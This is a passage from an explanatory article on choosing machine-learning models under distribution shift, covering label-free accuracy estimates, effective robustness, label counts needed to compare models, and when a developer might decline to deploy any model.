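The estimates are also hard to trust on a flat line, because Baek and colleagues found matching slopes only where the trend was strong. If *a* is zero, the formula reduces to OOD agreement alone. Suppose two of the 60% accurate models from the earlier example recognise the same 20% of the new cases and guess on the rest. If they guess independently, they agree on 60% of the cases, and the estimate is correct. If they both follow the same useless scanner artefact on the remaining cases, they agree on every case and the estimate is 100%, though their accuracy is still 60%, and without labels we can't tell which of these has happened.

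Other estimators have the same weakness to varying degrees. Some estimate accuracy as the model's average confidence, and others count the cases where its confidence exceeds a threshold. In Baek and colleagues' comparison, the average errors of four of these estimators ranged from 6.8 to 13.6 points on Camelyon17 and from 4.5 to 12.1 on iWildCam. On iWildCam, average confidence was slightly more accurate than the agreement method, which contradicts their claim that the agreement method is also more accurate where the trend is weak.

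An estimate with an error of 5.5 points can still help with selection if the candidates' true accuracies vary enough. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 6.9 points. By the formula for 20 candidates, choosing by such an estimate gains about 15 points when the true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.3 points when it is 1. An estimate made without labels may therefore be good enough to discard the worst models in a cloud, but it can't rank the models on a tight flat line.

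### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model's OOD accuracy exceeds what a fitted line predicts from its ID accuracy. Researchers use it to separate gains in robustness from OOD gains that follow from higher ID accuracy. Measuring it requires OOD labels, because the line is fitted using the OOD accuracies of many models.

Effective robustness can also lead to the wrong choice of model. On the rising line in the table of invented models, 80% ID accuracy goes with 63% OOD accuracy, and 95% with 87%. A new model with 80% ID and 66% OOD accuracy has an effective robustness of +3 points, while one with 95% and 86% has −1. The second is still the better choice for the new source, where it is 20 points more accurate.

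On a flat line, the predicted OOD accuracy is the same for every model, so effective robustness ranks models the same way OOD accuracy does. It can still help identify a new method that does better than ordinary models. If ordinary models all score about 30% OOD, a method that scores 40% stands out, whatever its ID accuracy. On a vertical line, the slope is so uncertain that the predicted values mean very little.

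### How many labels does a comparison take?

The number of labels depends mainly on how large a difference the developer wants to detect. Let *d* be the true difference in accuracy between two models, and ψ the share of cases that exactly one of them gets right. To detect the difference with 80% probability in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the developer needs about

n = (1.96√ψ + 0.84√(ψ − d²))² / d²

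independent cases, with both models tested on all of them.

| Difference in accuracy | Cases that exactly one model gets right | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 20% | 155 |
| 3 points | 10% | 870 |
| 3 points | 20% | 1,740 |
| 1 point | 20% | 15,700 |

In the third row, the better model would be right and the weaker one wrong on about 200 of the 1,740 cases, and the reverse would be true on about 148. Testing the models on separate samples would take many more cases, about 3,550 per sample at accuracies of 70% and 73%.

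A developer can avoid most of the labelling by running both models first and labelling only the cases on which they disagree, since the other cases don't affect the difference in accuracy. With two classes, exactly one model is right in each disagreement, so about 350 labels would be enough instead of 1,740. This method doesn't measure the accuracy of either model, which requires labels for a random sample of all cases.

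Grouped data further increases the number of cases needed. If images come in bursts of ten and the difference between the models has a correlation of 0.5 within a burst, the number needed rises from 1,740 to about 9,600. For tissue, the developer needs more slides rather than more patches per slide.

When models fall on a tight flat line, fine comparisons between them are a poor use of labels. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 15,700 cases (last row of the table), and choosing the better model gains only one point of accuracy. When the models form a cloud instead, 155 cases are enough to detect a 10-point difference between two of them.

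### A second unfamiliar source

A developer without labels from the new source may have them from a third source, such as another hospital. Wenzel and colleagues' results support using these labels, but only for the six tasks with more than one OOD test set, which don't include Camelyon17 or iWildCam. On Camelyon17, the trade-off in accuracy between two unfamiliar hospitals differed from model to model, so a third hospital can also be a poor guide.

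Testing on several additional sources is safer than testing on one, and the developer should look at the lowest result as well as the average. A model that scores 90%, 88% and 45% at three hospitals has almost the same average as one that scores 74% at all of them, but it is a much greater risk at a fourth. If the candidates are equally accurate on one new source but far apart on two others, something peculiar to the first source, such as unusual labels, may be causing the flat line.

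### Adapting the model or declining to use it

When all the candidates are equally poor, the developer needs a different model. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* remarks that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. The same applies when out-of-distribution accuracy stays flat. A few hundred labelled cases can't separate models whose accuracy differs by one point, but the developer can use them to retrain the last layer or move a cut-off. The developer must keep some aside to test the result.

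Adaptation with unlabelled data is less reliable. Many methods train a network to represent inputs from the old and new sources similarly. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) explains that such methods often align spurious attributes, such as backgrounds, instead of the features that determine the label. In its tests with spurious correlations and very little unlabelled data, some existing methods did worse than standard training. The paper's own method improved on standard training by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA (face photographs) and 6.6% on coloured digits.

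These gains are large, but the three benchmarks test for spurious correlations. A flat line can have other causes, such as a change in how the labels are defined, which a developer can't detect from unlabelled data. A flat line can also appear after adaptation, as it did with FTAT on the income models. The developer therefore has to test an adapted model, like any other candidate, on labelled data from the new source.

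Sometimes the right choice is to use none of the models. Zhang, Jeong and colleagues argue in *Position* that benchmarks help developers pick out promising language models for medical uses but cannot establish that a model is ready for use. The developer should compare the best candidate with a constant answer and with what would happen without a model.

Declining to choose any model for the shifted data is easier to justify when the models lie on a flat line than when they form a cloud. A cloud may already contain a good enough model, and a modest number of labels could be enough to identify it. When the line is flat and far below the required accuracy, neither choosing a different model nor raising ID accuracy along the same line will close the gap. A hospital in that position can keep using the model on cases that resemble the training data and leave the others to its staff until it has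 enough labels to train on.
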